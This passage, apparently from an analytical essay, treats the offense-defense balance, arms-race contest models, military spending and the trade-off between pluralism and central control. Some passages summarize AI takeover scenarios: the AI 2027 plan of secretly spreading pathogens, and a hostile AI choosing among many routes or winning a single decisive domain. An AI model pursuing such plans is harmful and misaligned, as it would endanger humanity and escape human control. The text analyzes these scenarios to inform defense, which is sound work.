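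Closed states are probably worse than open ones at discovering new weapons, since they learn little from abroad and discourage independent thought. But Caplan notes that totalitarian methods can be very effective when a regime makes one goal its top priority, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. The danger is therefore greatest once scientists elsewhere have published the basic idea and mostly hard work remains.

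The Course Correct doubts that we should want a world in which states rely on defense alone and let their rivals' capabilities grow indefinitely. Good defenses at home don't enable a country to disarm a rival whose defenses are even better. After 1991, inspectors uncovered secret nuclear and biological weapons programs in Iraq, but Iraq had let the inspectors in only because it had just lost a war. If defense dominated completely, nobody could impose inspections this way on a government with something to hide.

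Inspection also threatens the privacy that dissidents need. Caplan quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who thinks people should be willing to let international inspectors search their freezers for anthrax if evidence points to them, because their lives matter more than sovereignty over their freezers. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a world government might do major harm for minor gains.

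Wright's condition that the inspectors have evidence is hard to meet. If one of a city's million homes contained a secret laboratory, searching 10,000 homes at random would give a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If records showed that only a thousand households had bought the necessary equipment, a thousand searches would be enough. But to compile that list, the authorities would have to track what everybody bought, so fewer searches would require more surveillance. Dissidents need much the same locked rooms, unrecorded purchases and private messages as a secret laboratory does, so surveillance that can find a fermenter in any apartment can also find a dissident's printing press.

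The conflict between liberty and security is less severe for weapons that require a large organization. Inspectors can visit military bases, pharmaceutical factories and government laboratories without reading private letters. As the smallest group that could cause a catastrophe shrinks, inspectors have to look in more private places. Liberty and security are therefore easiest to reconcile when governments run the dangerous programs, but strong borders also protect those programs best.

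### Replies on behalf of pluralism

People can leave a bad state if there are other states to go to. Caplan argues that competition between governments puts pressure on them to treat people well, since otherwise they lose population and capital. Emigrants can also reveal secret weapons programs, as Pasechnik did. But a regime can use its border defenses to keep people in, since sensors that detect approaching soldiers will also detect departing refugees. About 3.5 million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and few escaped afterward. Natural barriers can also keep people in. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* argues that the harsh conditions and vast distances of space would encourage isolation and self-sufficiency, and with them despotism. Emigration is therefore a good safeguard only if the ruler does not control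 the means of leaving.

Another reply is to strengthen individuals rather than states. In a 1961 passage quoted by the Independent Institute (1983), Quigley hoped for new weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile and democracy could revive. But cheap weapons also help the few people who want to kill at random. Personal defenses avoid much of this problem. Masks, air filters and encrypted phones meet Quigley's two tests for amateur weapons, because many people can afford them and learn to use them quickly. A missile shield or an army of robot guards does not meet those tests.

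Personal defenses such as filters and encryption can protect dissidents from a virus and help them organize a protest, but can't stop the police from arresting or shooting them. A government may also ban the devices or require manufacturers to weaken them. Personal defenses are therefore much better at preserving freedom, by making a future takeover harder, than at helping people whose government already controls the factories, the networks and the army.

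Outsiders might also be able to verify that a state was keeping its promises without learning its other secrets. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests that industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies sign a weekly approval. The same signatures would apply to every device, so the bodies could not shut down one country's computers and spare another's. This would restrain a program without anyone entering its buildings, as long as the country could not make its own hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs might let a laboratory show that none of its orders contained certain genetic sequences, without disclosing the orders.

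These methods cover only the equipment and records that they monitor, so even a perfect proof about one laboratory provides no evidence about a second that the government never declared. Some weapons can be detected from abroad. In 2006, for example, foreign monitoring stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, even though the explosion was very small by nuclear standards. A virus stored in a freezer emits no signal that such stations could detect. Verification with limited disclosure is therefore promising for nuclear tests and large AI projects but much less so for biological weapons, where the need for it may be greatest.

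Finally, a captured world authority would leave no outside refuge. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian. He guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if that number falls to one.

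These estimates favor many countries over one by a factor of 250, but they concern only tyranny over the whole world. A fair comparison must also count people in national tyrannies that become permanent. At face value, a 25 per cent chance of global tyranny means that, on average, 25 per cent of humanity would live under one. If defense dominance made only North Korea's regime permanent, the share would be about 0.3 per cent. If it did so for every government that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free", the share would be about 40 per cent. Most of those governments are far less oppressive than a totalitarian state, and many would probably still change from within. The case for pluralism therefore depends heavily on keeping such change possible, which border defenses alone cannot do.

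## Resource costs of permanent defensive competition

A world of many powers can be safe from conquest but expensive to defend. Each power must keep paying for defenses as long as its neighbors could attack, which leaves less money for schools, medicine and research. If the balance between offense and defense stops changing at technological maturity but the rivalry continues, this spending never ends. Economists who study conflict have a simple model of how large it could become.

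### The contest model

Suppose two countries claim an oil field worth $100 billion, and no court can settle the dispute. Each buys weapons and gets a share of the field in proportion to what it spends. If both spend $25 billion, each gets half the field and comes out $25 billion ahead. Neither can do better by changing its own budget while the other's stays the same. A country that spent $30 billion would get 54.5 per cent of the field and net $24.5 billion, and one that spent $20 billion would net $24.4 billion. Both would prefer that neither had weapons, since each would then gain $50 billion, but either could then take the whole field by buying a few. The two countries therefore spend half of the field's value on weapons, even if they never fight.

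More generally, let *n* rivals compete for a prize worth R. A rival that spends x_i gets the share

p_i = x_i^m / (x_1^m + ... + x_n^m)

If the rivals don't mind risk, p_i can also stand for the chance of winning the whole prize. The exponent *m*, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly relative spending affects the outcome. A country that spends twice as much as its only rival gets 53 per cent of the prize when *m* is 0.2, 67 per cent when *m* is 1, and 80 per cent when *m* is 2. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that *m* was higher with the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than with the feudal levies of the Middle Ages.

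Each rival wants to maximize p_i × R − x_i. It keeps adding to its budget until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

m × p_i × (1 − p_i) × R / x_i = 1

Identical rivals each end up with a share of 1/n, so each spends m(n − 1)R/n². Multiplying by *n* and dividing by R gives the fraction of the prize that they spend between them:

m(n − 1)/n

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Rivals (*n*) | Share of the prize they spend | What each has left, as a share of the prize |
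|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 90 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.2 | 10 | 18 per cent | 8.2 per cent |

Ten rivals who could each have had a tenth of the prize are left with a hundredth each if decisiveness is 1, but keep most of their tenth if it is 0.2.

In *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007) derive the same formula and show that it holds for identical, risk-neutral rivals as long as *m* is at most n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above it, they would lose money if they all took part, so each stays out some of the time, and average spending falls below the value of the prize.

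A country that stays out of an arms race may have to surrender, whereas a company can stay out of a patent race at no loss. Very high decisiveness is therefore more likely to reduce the number of independent states than to save them money.

### When an order without a ruler lasts

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion. The economist Jack Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" to mean a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a fragile spontaneous order rather than chaos. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, so that *m* is low enough, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it can turn into a hierarchy or into "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory, as with fish that eat what they find in the open sea.

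The simple contest above shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose that a power needs 2 per cent of the prize to survive. If *m* is 1, each of *n* rivals is left with 1/n² of the prize, so at most seven can survive, compared with forty if *m* is 0.2. The same total wealth might therefore support dozens of independent powers under one military technology but only a handful under another.

Low decisiveness resembles defense dominance but is not the same thing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, represent a defender's advantage by a separate number, the defender's chance of winning when both sides have equal weapons. Suppose that two countries each hold half of a disputed territory, that *m* is 1, and that a defender wins four times out of five against an equal force. If the same weapons serve for attack and defense, the two countries together spend

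2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent

of the territory's value on arms, compared with 50 per cent if the defender had no advantage. Strong defense therefore makes peace cheaper as well as safer.

But an advantage against an equal force may not protect a small country from a large one. If an attacker outspends this defender ten to one, the defender has a 29 per cent chance of holding its territory when *m* is 1 and only a 4 per cent chance when *m* is 2. If the defender had no advantage but *m* were 0.2, its chance would be 39 per cent. Where powers are very unequal, pluralism may depend more on low decisiveness than on the defender's advantage. The model also assumes that everyone wants to own the prize, so it does not cover attackers who would rather destroy it.

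The expense of permanent rivalry can become a reason for war. Skaperdas gives an example in which two states divide 100 units of output, and each must spend 20 on weapons in every period. If they settle, each nets 30. A war destroys 20 units, which reduces each side's expected income in the current period to 20. But it also eliminates the loser, so the winner then keeps all 100 units without arming. Each side's expected income in the next period is 50 after a war and 30 after a settlement. War is the better gamble for a state that values income in the next period at more than half as much as income today. If the rivalry would otherwise continue forever, the threshold falls to a third.

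States that care more about the long term are therefore more tempted to fight. The temptation disappears if defenses are so good that no war could eliminate a rival.

### What the world spends

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, which was 2.5 per cent of world GDP, or $352 per person. Switzerland spent 0.8 per cent of its GDP, China 1.7 per cent, the United States 3.1 per cent and Russia 7.5 per cent. Ukraine's spending rose from 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2025, so the model's worst cases are not purely theoretical for a country fighting for its existence.

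Keeping a nuclear deterrent is part of this cost. According to SIPRI, the United States allocated $9.9 billion in 2025 to its nuclear-armed Columbia-class submarine program alone. That is slightly more than Romania spent on its entire armed forces.

Military budgets understate the cost of conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, point out that official figures leave out some spending on intelligence, veterans' care and nominally civilian research. War also does damage that does not appear in any budget. They cite an estimate, based on a large sample of countries over thirty years, that conflict of all kinds cost the average country the equivalent of 8 per cent of its consumption. For many poor countries the figure was about half. But much of this damage came from civil wars, which a world government might not prevent.

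### Why the share is so low

Even so, 2.5 per cent is far below 50 or 90 per cent, probably mainly because most of the world's income is not at risk of being seized. Nobody in Portugal expects Spain to take Portuguese wages, and an invader would find it hard to carry off a population's skills.

Skaperdas and Vaidya include this in their model by assuming that a fraction σ of income is secure, because laws, treaties or customs protect it. The two sides dispute the rest, but strength need not decide how they divide it. A second number, β, measures how much weapons count. At one extreme (β = 1), each side gets a share in proportion to its arms. At the other (β = 0), they split the disputed income equally however well armed they are, as people might in what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society. When *m* is 1, the two sides together spend the following share of their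 total income on weapons:

β(1 − σ)/2

If no income is secure and strength decides everything, rivals spend half their income on the contest. If 90 per cent of income is secure and β is 0.5, they spend 2.5 per cent, which matches the world's actual share. Many other combinations would give the same result, so the match does not establish either value. But the example shows that fairly ordinary restraint can cut spending on rivalry by a factor of twenty without any ruler.

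Complete trust is unstable if war would destroy less than half of the disputed income, because a side that secretly bought a few weapons could attack an unarmed neighbor and come out ahead. Restraint can also weaken, and Skaperdas and Vaidya think that the institutions and norms that limited conquest after 1945 have been eroding for decades. According to SIPRI, world military spending rose by 41 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, and Europe's doubled, although the world total rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP.

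Today's share therefore reflects the cost of rivalry in a world where treaties, deterrence and settled borders keep most wealth out of dispute. The share might rise in a future with less of this protection or many more powers, or fall if cheap, durable defenses left little to gain by arming.

### What competition selects for

Over long periods, competition affects which societies prosper as well as how much they spend. In the model that Skaperdas uses, a more productive country gives up more output when it diverts resources to weapons, so it arms less and gets a smaller share of the combined output. Suppose that two countries have equal resources, one is four times as productive, *m* is 1, and everything they produce is open to seizure. The productive country puts 42 per cent of its resources into weapons, the other puts in 83 per cent, and the productive country ends up with only a third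 of the combined output. Skaperdas compares the less productive country to the tribal federations of Central Asia that repeatedly conquered richer, settled states. He adds that the result does not always hold and that some productive countries have also been powerful.

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar idea to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). If nobody owns the stars before settlers reach them, whoever arrives first can use them. Settlers who stay to build something lasting fall behind those who quickly turn each new system's resources into more and faster ships. Hanson argues that this selection would eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, almost regardless of what their ancestors wanted. These settlers could consume resources that a patient civilization would have put to better use.

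A race to claim unowned resources can be wasteful even if nobody attacks anyone, so defensive technology would not prevent the waste. It might even increase it, because if settlers can hold their claims forever, they have more reason to burn resources to arrive first. Only an agreement about who owns unclaimed resources, enforceable across enormous distances, would remove the reason to race.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that competition could gradually eliminate what people value. Play, art and friendship may have helped our ancestors survive, but they might be a handicap in a future economy of minds that can copy and modify themselves. Minds that did nothing but work could multiply faster and come to own nearly everything. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, and that carrying out such a policy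 would require a singleton.

A small difference in growth is enough to produce this effect. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other takes more leisure and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the first is about 130 times as rich as the second, which holds less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth.

But the slower community is about 20,000 times richer than when it started, and its members may not mind being a small minority if they can protect what they have. Whether they can depends again on decisiveness. If both communities spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms, the slower one can hold 27 per cent of whatever they dispute when *m* is 0.2, but less than 1 per cent when *m* is 1. When conflict is indecisive, strong defenses could therefore preserve a way of life that would lose an open competition, though not its share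 of the universe. This will reassure people who mainly want to be left alone more than people who care how most of the universe's resources are used.

### Too little shared defense

Rivals spend too much on weapons because each ignores the harm its weapons do to the others. Countries spend too little on many protective technologies because they ignore the benefit to others when they set their budgets. For example, a country that detects an epidemic early and stops it also protects its neighbors, who pay nothing.

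Suppose that ten equal countries fund disease monitoring, and that each doubling of their total spending is worth the same amount to every country. If each country counts only its own benefit, which is a tenth of the total, the ten together spend only a tenth of what would be best for them as a group. The same ten countries could thus waste 90 per cent of a disputed prize on weapons while underfunding monitoring by 90 per cent.

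*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result for cyberattacks that spread among AI agents in the financial system. In its model, firms that decide separately invest too little in prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to how far damage can spread. The setting is narrow and the numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning also applies to a virus that crosses borders.

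Some defenses protect their owners by diverting attacks to others. A burglar alarm that sends the thief next door harms the neighbors, so households may buy too many alarms. A border wall can have the same effect. Defenders in a pluralistic world therefore tend to buy too many defenses that divert attacks and too few that stop attacks for everyone.

Military alliances have a milder version of the problem, since one member's army helps to protect the rest. Nine of NATO's 32 members spent less than 2 per cent of GDP on their armed forces in 2025, and Germany passed that level for the first time since 1990. Some of these countries may have felt safe. But Germany's increase, like Europe's generally, came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that governments pay more once the danger is obvious, and in an epidemic that may be too late.

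A world authority could fund shared defenses by taxing everyone. A treaty with a fixed scale of contributions could also fund them, as long as enough countries joined and paid.

### What central control would cost instead

Central control would save some of the money that countries now spend on arming against one another, but not all of it. A world government would still need forces to deter or put down revolts. Brazil, which has little reason to fear invasion, spends 1.1 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces. If a world government needed about as much, and also ran a surveillance system like the High-tech Panopticon at about 1 per cent of GDP, it would save only

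2.5 − 1.1 − 1 = 0.4 per cent

of world GDP. The calculation is crude, and a government that many people hated might need far larger forces.

Lost experimentation could easily cost more than this. If a single set of rules slowed economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.9 per cent, after about 26 years the world would be 2.5 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been, a loss equal to the share of output it now spends on its armed forces. After a century it would be 9 per cent poorer. Nobody knows whether central control would slow growth, and it might speed growth up by preventing wars. Military rivalry has also contributed to inventions such as computers and the internet, although Skaperdas and Vaidya reasonably ask why governments shouldn't fund civilian research directly.

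Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that traditional hierarchies tend to reduce conflict among subjects but shift it to rival rulers. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but factions could still compete to control it. Skaperdas warns that this kind of competition could use up everything that a monopoly on government had saved.

The contest formula gives an idea of the possible scale. Suppose control of the world government is worth 10 per cent of world GDP to whoever holds it, and ten equal factions compete for it. If *m* is 1, they spend 9 per cent of world GDP on the struggle, more than three times the present military burden. If *m* is 0.2, perhaps because courts and elections limit what money and force can achieve, they spend 1.8 per cent. Limiting the powers of the office would also reduce spending. If control were worth only 1 per cent of world GDP, the factions would spend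 0.9 per cent even if *m* were 1.

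## Mixed balances across domains

Attackers might have the advantage in biology and defenders in computing, with persuasion and physical force somewhere in between. Whether such a world counts as offense-dominant depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

### Can one domain make up for another?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presented Buterin with an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argued that AI will probably speed up research in many directions at once, and that if even one of them favors attackers, that could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin answered that defense-dominant domains can compensate for an offense-dominant one, as he thinks they often have. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he finds it unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

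The example of cannons and ramparts doesn't quite support the claim. After cannons made tall castle walls useless, engineers built low, thick ramparts that could absorb the shot. The ramparts offset the cannons, but within a single domain and against the same attackers. Defenses in computing and biology don't offset each other's weaknesses like this. A perfectly secure computer wouldn't stop a pathogen from spreading through a school. Nuclear missiles also make it hard to believe that attackers have gained nothing since the Middle Ages, at least if their goal is to destroy cities.

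Buterin is still right about attacks that require hacking. He says in the same interview that better cybersecurity would rule out every disaster scenario in which an AI has to hack something. However, it cannot prevent a catastrophe that bypasses computers altogether.

### Alternative routes and necessary steps

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gives a method for telling the two cases apart. A burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination or cut the safe open, and any one of these is enough. But to learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. An attacker pays only for the cheapest of several alternatives but must pay for every necessary step.

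In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, presumably because the burglar can hire thugs to make threats instead.

The same distinction applies to probabilities. Suppose that three domains each offer a complete route to catastrophe, with independent yearly chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 5 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is

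1 − 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 5.2 per cent

Halving both of the small risks reduces the total risk only to 5.1 per cent, while halving the large one reduces it to 2.7 per cent. The total depends almost entirely on the weakest domain, so better defenses in the others reduce it very little.

Now suppose that an attack has to succeed in all three domains, and that its chances are 50 per cent in two of them and 2 per cent in the third. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

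0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5 per cent

In this case, one strong defense does compensate for weak ones. Even if the defenses in the two weak domains collapsed, the attack would succeed only 2 per cent of the time, provided that their collapse did not also weaken the third.

Dai's argument assumes that an attacker has alternative routes, and it gets stronger as the number of routes grows. If AI opens twenty new lines of research, and each has a 90 per cent chance of favoring defense, the chance that all twenty do is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. That figure is too low if one defense covers several lines, as clean air protects against many viruses. But being fairly optimistic about each technology separately doesn't justify optimism about all of them together.

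Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, combine the two structures in a mathematical model. The attacker needs to take only one target to win a "weakest-link" network, but every target to win a "best-shot" network. The defender has several networks of both kinds and loses if any one of them falls. Whichever side commits more force to a target wins it. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one network, chosen at random, so the defender can't safely neglect any of them. The attacker concentrates on a single target if that network is weakest-link and strikes every target if it is best-shot. In an earlier experiment with a single weakest-link network, participants who played the attacker struck one random target more than 80 per cent of the time.

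Civilization is in a similar position if any one of several plots could devastate it but each plot has many steps. Attackers can choose among the plots, which favors offense, but they must complete every step of the one they choose, which favors defense. The overall risk is at least as high as the risk from the plot most likely to succeed, and the risk from each plot is no higher than the chance of completing its hardest step.

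In other contests, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* adds a third case to weakest link and best shot, called "total effort", in which only the sum of everyone's contributions matters. War between states is often closer to this. Ukraine had almost no navy in 2022, but Buterin points out that it cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. It did so largely with missiles and drones launched from land. His claim therefore fits a country trying to survive a war better than a world trying to prevent a pandemic.

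### How real attacks combine domains

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993. Nobody died, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Its plan required a deadly strain, a way to grow it and a way to spread it, and failure at any one step was enough to ruin the plan. Although the difficulty of biological weapons had protected the city from anthrax, the cult also had chemists, and in 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

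| Attack | Steps that must all succeed | Other routes to a similar result | Defenses that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's anthrax release | Get a deadly strain, grow it, spread it | Chemical weapons | Control of dangerous strains, but only against biological attacks |
| Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges | Exploit several software flaws, reach computers that are not online, damage the machines | Air strikes | Secure software, or strict control of portable drives |
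| Ransomware | Break into a company, lock its files, collect a payment | Thousands of other companies | Good security at one company protects that company; better security at most of them reduces the total |
| A pandemic started by an amateur | Learn the methods, get materials, make the virus, release it, have it spread | Other viruses | Screening of DNA orders, clean air, vaccines |
| The AI attack in *AI 2027* | Infect people unnoticed, trigger the pathogens, kill the survivors | Methods that nobody has foreseen | Early detection, clean air, defenses against drones |

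In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that the AI's plan in the scenario would fail at several steps. For example, continual genetic sequencing might expose even an attack that combines several pathogens and chemicals, each harmless by itself. This is a good argument against that particular plan, but in an online discussion of Buterin's reply, Abram Demski objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than the one in the scenario. If it can choose among many plans, blocking one may achieve little.

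Security advice usually favors layered defenses. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, because good designers build in spare capacity, as with an aircraft that can fly after an engine fails. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* likewise recommends a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which each layer covers holes in the others, but it also warns that a hostile AI could defeat the whole arrangement by winning in any single domain that is sufficient for a takeover. These points can both be true, because layers work against an attacker who has to pass through all of them, but another route may avoid them entirely.

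Strengthening defenses in one domain can also redirect attackers to others. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, the essay from The Course Correct about Countryland's walls, warns that attempts to help defenders often just move the attacker's advantage elsewhere. This still helps if the remaining routes are harder, as in Schneier's example, where the burglar's costs tripled. It may do more harm than good if attackers turn from stealing money to something more destructive.

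Secure computers cannot stop a pathogen, but insecure ones can prevent people from stopping it. Buterin's biological defenses work only if an attacker can't disable them by hacking or persuade people not to use them. Suppose that filters and vaccines would defeat a pathogen 95 per cent of the time, but that an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling them first and would then be certain to succeed. The attack succeeds with probability

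0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 per cent

Raising the effectiveness of the filters and vaccines to 99 per cent reduces this only to about 21 per cent. Halving the chance of a successful hack reduces it to 14.5 per cent. In this example, the best investment against a biological attack is in computer security. But no amount of computer security can bring the risk below 5 per cent, the risk that remains when the biological defenses work as designed.

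### Evidence from each domain

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI can reduce the expertise needed for work in biology, but that its effect on the actual danger is very uncertain. They cite the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well people and AI models troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures. Specialists with internet access correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44 per cent of the 322 questions and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. Developers have since released much stronger models.

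However, a person who knows how to fix a failed experiment still needs equipment, materials and skilled hands. "Uplift" studies come closer to measuring the danger by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. They use harmless substitute tasks, since practicing with real weapons could break the law. Bengio and colleagues report that one recent study found substantial help from AI without safeguards, while earlier studies, which had small samples and used weaker models, found little or none. Safeguards on specialized tools are rare. In one survey, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had them.

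AI has therefore weakened one of several barriers. If a plotter's chance of mastering the methods rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the plot's overall chance of success rises fivefold, other things being equal. But that overall chance still can't exceed the chance of getting the materials, so screening DNA orders is more important than before. Screening will protect less if amateurs can make the DNA themselves.

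In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computing and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. Lohn found no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. One argument is that attackers need only one success, and another is that they must penetrate all defenses. Both can be true, because a criminal can choose any of a thousand companies but must then get past every safeguard at the chosen one.

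The balance also differs greatly from company to company. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) contrasts technology giants that invest heavily in security with "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software and have few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Many such companies have been safe mainly because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, but as AI makes attacks cheaper, smaller targets become worth attacking.

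Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a system with ten flaws shows how much this could matter. If AI lets both sides raise their effort from one unit to ten, the expected number of zero days falls from 0.9 to none. But if only the attacker does so, it rises to

10 × (10 − 1)/10 = 9

The same tools can therefore make one company almost invulnerable and its neighbor ten times as exposed.

AI already helps defenders who can act quickly on what it finds. Murphy and Stone cite a case in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. But AI also helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have become better at finding vulnerabilities, and that AI developers increasingly report that attackers, some linked to states, are using their models.

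Finding a flaw also protects nobody until developers fix it and users install the fix. Suppose researchers using AI find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites use, and news of it leaks before the fix is ready. Some owners could take their websites offline until they had installed the fix, but a hospital or a power grid couldn't take its systems offline so easily.

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. This doesn't settle which side benefits, because both sides in a dispute can use open persuasion. Some defenses already exist. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone.

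The balance could be very different if one AI dominated public debate and people heard little from anyone else. Comparing the persuasiveness of single messages reveals little about that situation. Buterin welcomes signs that the internet is becoming more fragmented, since he thinks people are harder to manipulate when their information is more varied.

For physical force, the evidence is mostly expert judgment about recent wars. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarizes "Easier to Start, Harder to Win", an essay by Shashank Joshi, the outgoing defense editor of The Economist. Joshi emphasizes that sensors, networks, satellites and especially drones have made the battlefield more transparent. An army that can't hide will find it hard to mass its forces for a breakthrough, but it can still destroy targets that its drones can see. This probably favors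 defense under the definitions based on conquest, but it may favor offense for an attacker who only wants to do damage.

### During the transition and after it

Most of this evidence concerns a transition, in which new means of attack already exist but people have not yet installed the defenses. The mature balance is what would hold once everyone had the best physically possible defenses. Buterin draws this distinction in his reply to Dai. He finds it very plausible that the technological ceiling is reasonably good for defense, but he accepts that the transition could be rocky. Sudden advances upset borders and agreements that rested on what each side could gain by force, and leaders may then become opportunistic.

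A dangerous transition can carry more total risk than the much longer, safer period that follows it. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year for ten years, the total risk over the decade is 40 per cent. If the decade passes without a catastrophe and the chance then falls to 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over the following century is less than 10 per cent. Shortening the transition from ten years to three would reduce its risk from 40 to 14 per cent.

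Much of the danger in a transition comes from delay. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that people needed about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A company that installed updates within two weeks would usually have been safe from attackers who learned of the flaw from the update. If AI reduces the three weeks to one day, the same company is exposed for up to 13 days, although its defenses are no worse. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft published a fix.

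Some delays should shrink as defensive tools improve, but others have little to do with technology. Bengio and colleagues note that hospitals, utilities and other critical services can't easily adopt AI security tools without a standard way to check their quality, while attackers have no such constraint. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI must obey the law. Buterin complained in 2024 that little was being done to install indoor air filters everywhere, even though experts agreed on their value. So a defense that is cheap and effective in theory can remain absent for years.

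The mature balance may also differ between domains. Wiblin suggested in the interview that software may favor defense because people can change it almost at will, so whoever finds a weakness can usually repair it. Human bodies are "legacy" technology that nobody can patch in this way. If an AI designs a virus that the immune system can't fight, nobody can quickly rewrite the genes of eight billion people. Buterin replied that machines can protect the people behind them, for example by warning them of fraud. Air filters could similarly protect lungs, because engineers can improve a filter even if they can't redesign a lung.

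Buterin expects sudden jumps in both offense and defense in biology. Existing monitoring might catch a slightly modified Covid virus, because laboratories already know what to look for, but an entirely new pathogen would be much harder to detect. Far better air cleaning could limit how fast any airborne disease spreads. Nanotechnology might then give attackers a weapon that filters can't stop. The balance once the technology matures depends on which of these jumps are possible and how large each can be.

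Present evidence is therefore a poor guide to the mature balance. Models that can solve problems in virology might help people make weapons or vaccines, and we can't tell from their test scores which use will eventually matter more. If AI finds many new software flaws, it could be because AI is using up a finite supply, or because programmers are adding flaws as fast as AI can find them. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by searching old code that nobody is changing. If increasingly powerful tools found fewer and fewer flaws in it, that would support Buterin's optimism about software. Biology has no equally safe test, because the most informative experiment would be to design the worst possible pathogen and see whether anything could stop it.

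## Central control over offense-dominant technologies only

If attackers have the advantage in some domains and defenders in others, one set of institutions for all technology will probably be too strict for some technologies and too lax for others. Domain partition is a compromise in which a central authority controls only the technologies that nobody can defend against, and many independent states, companies and people control the rest. For example, a world that could secure its computers but could not stop a nuclear missile would centralize control of uranium but not of software.

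The compromise is attractive because the total risk of catastrophe depends mostly on the weakest domain. If central control works there, extending it to other domains adds little safety. A narrow authority also has less power to misuse, and its mistakes about reactors would not hold back medicine.

Still, a mixed balance does not by itself justify mixed institutions. The argument also assumes that people know which domains favor attackers, and that neither deterrence nor a defense at some other step of the attack would be enough. Above all, it assumes that an authority can control one technology without controlling everything else. That depends on four conditions:

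1. **Separable ingredients.** The weapon requires materials or equipment that most peaceful activity can do without.
2. **A narrow supply point.** Those ingredients pass through a few mines, factories or companies.
3. **Observable violations.** Outsiders can tell that someone is breaking the rules, and can tell early enough to act.
4. **Enforcement without supremacy everywhere.** Other countries can stop or contain a violator even if no single power dominates the world.

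### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

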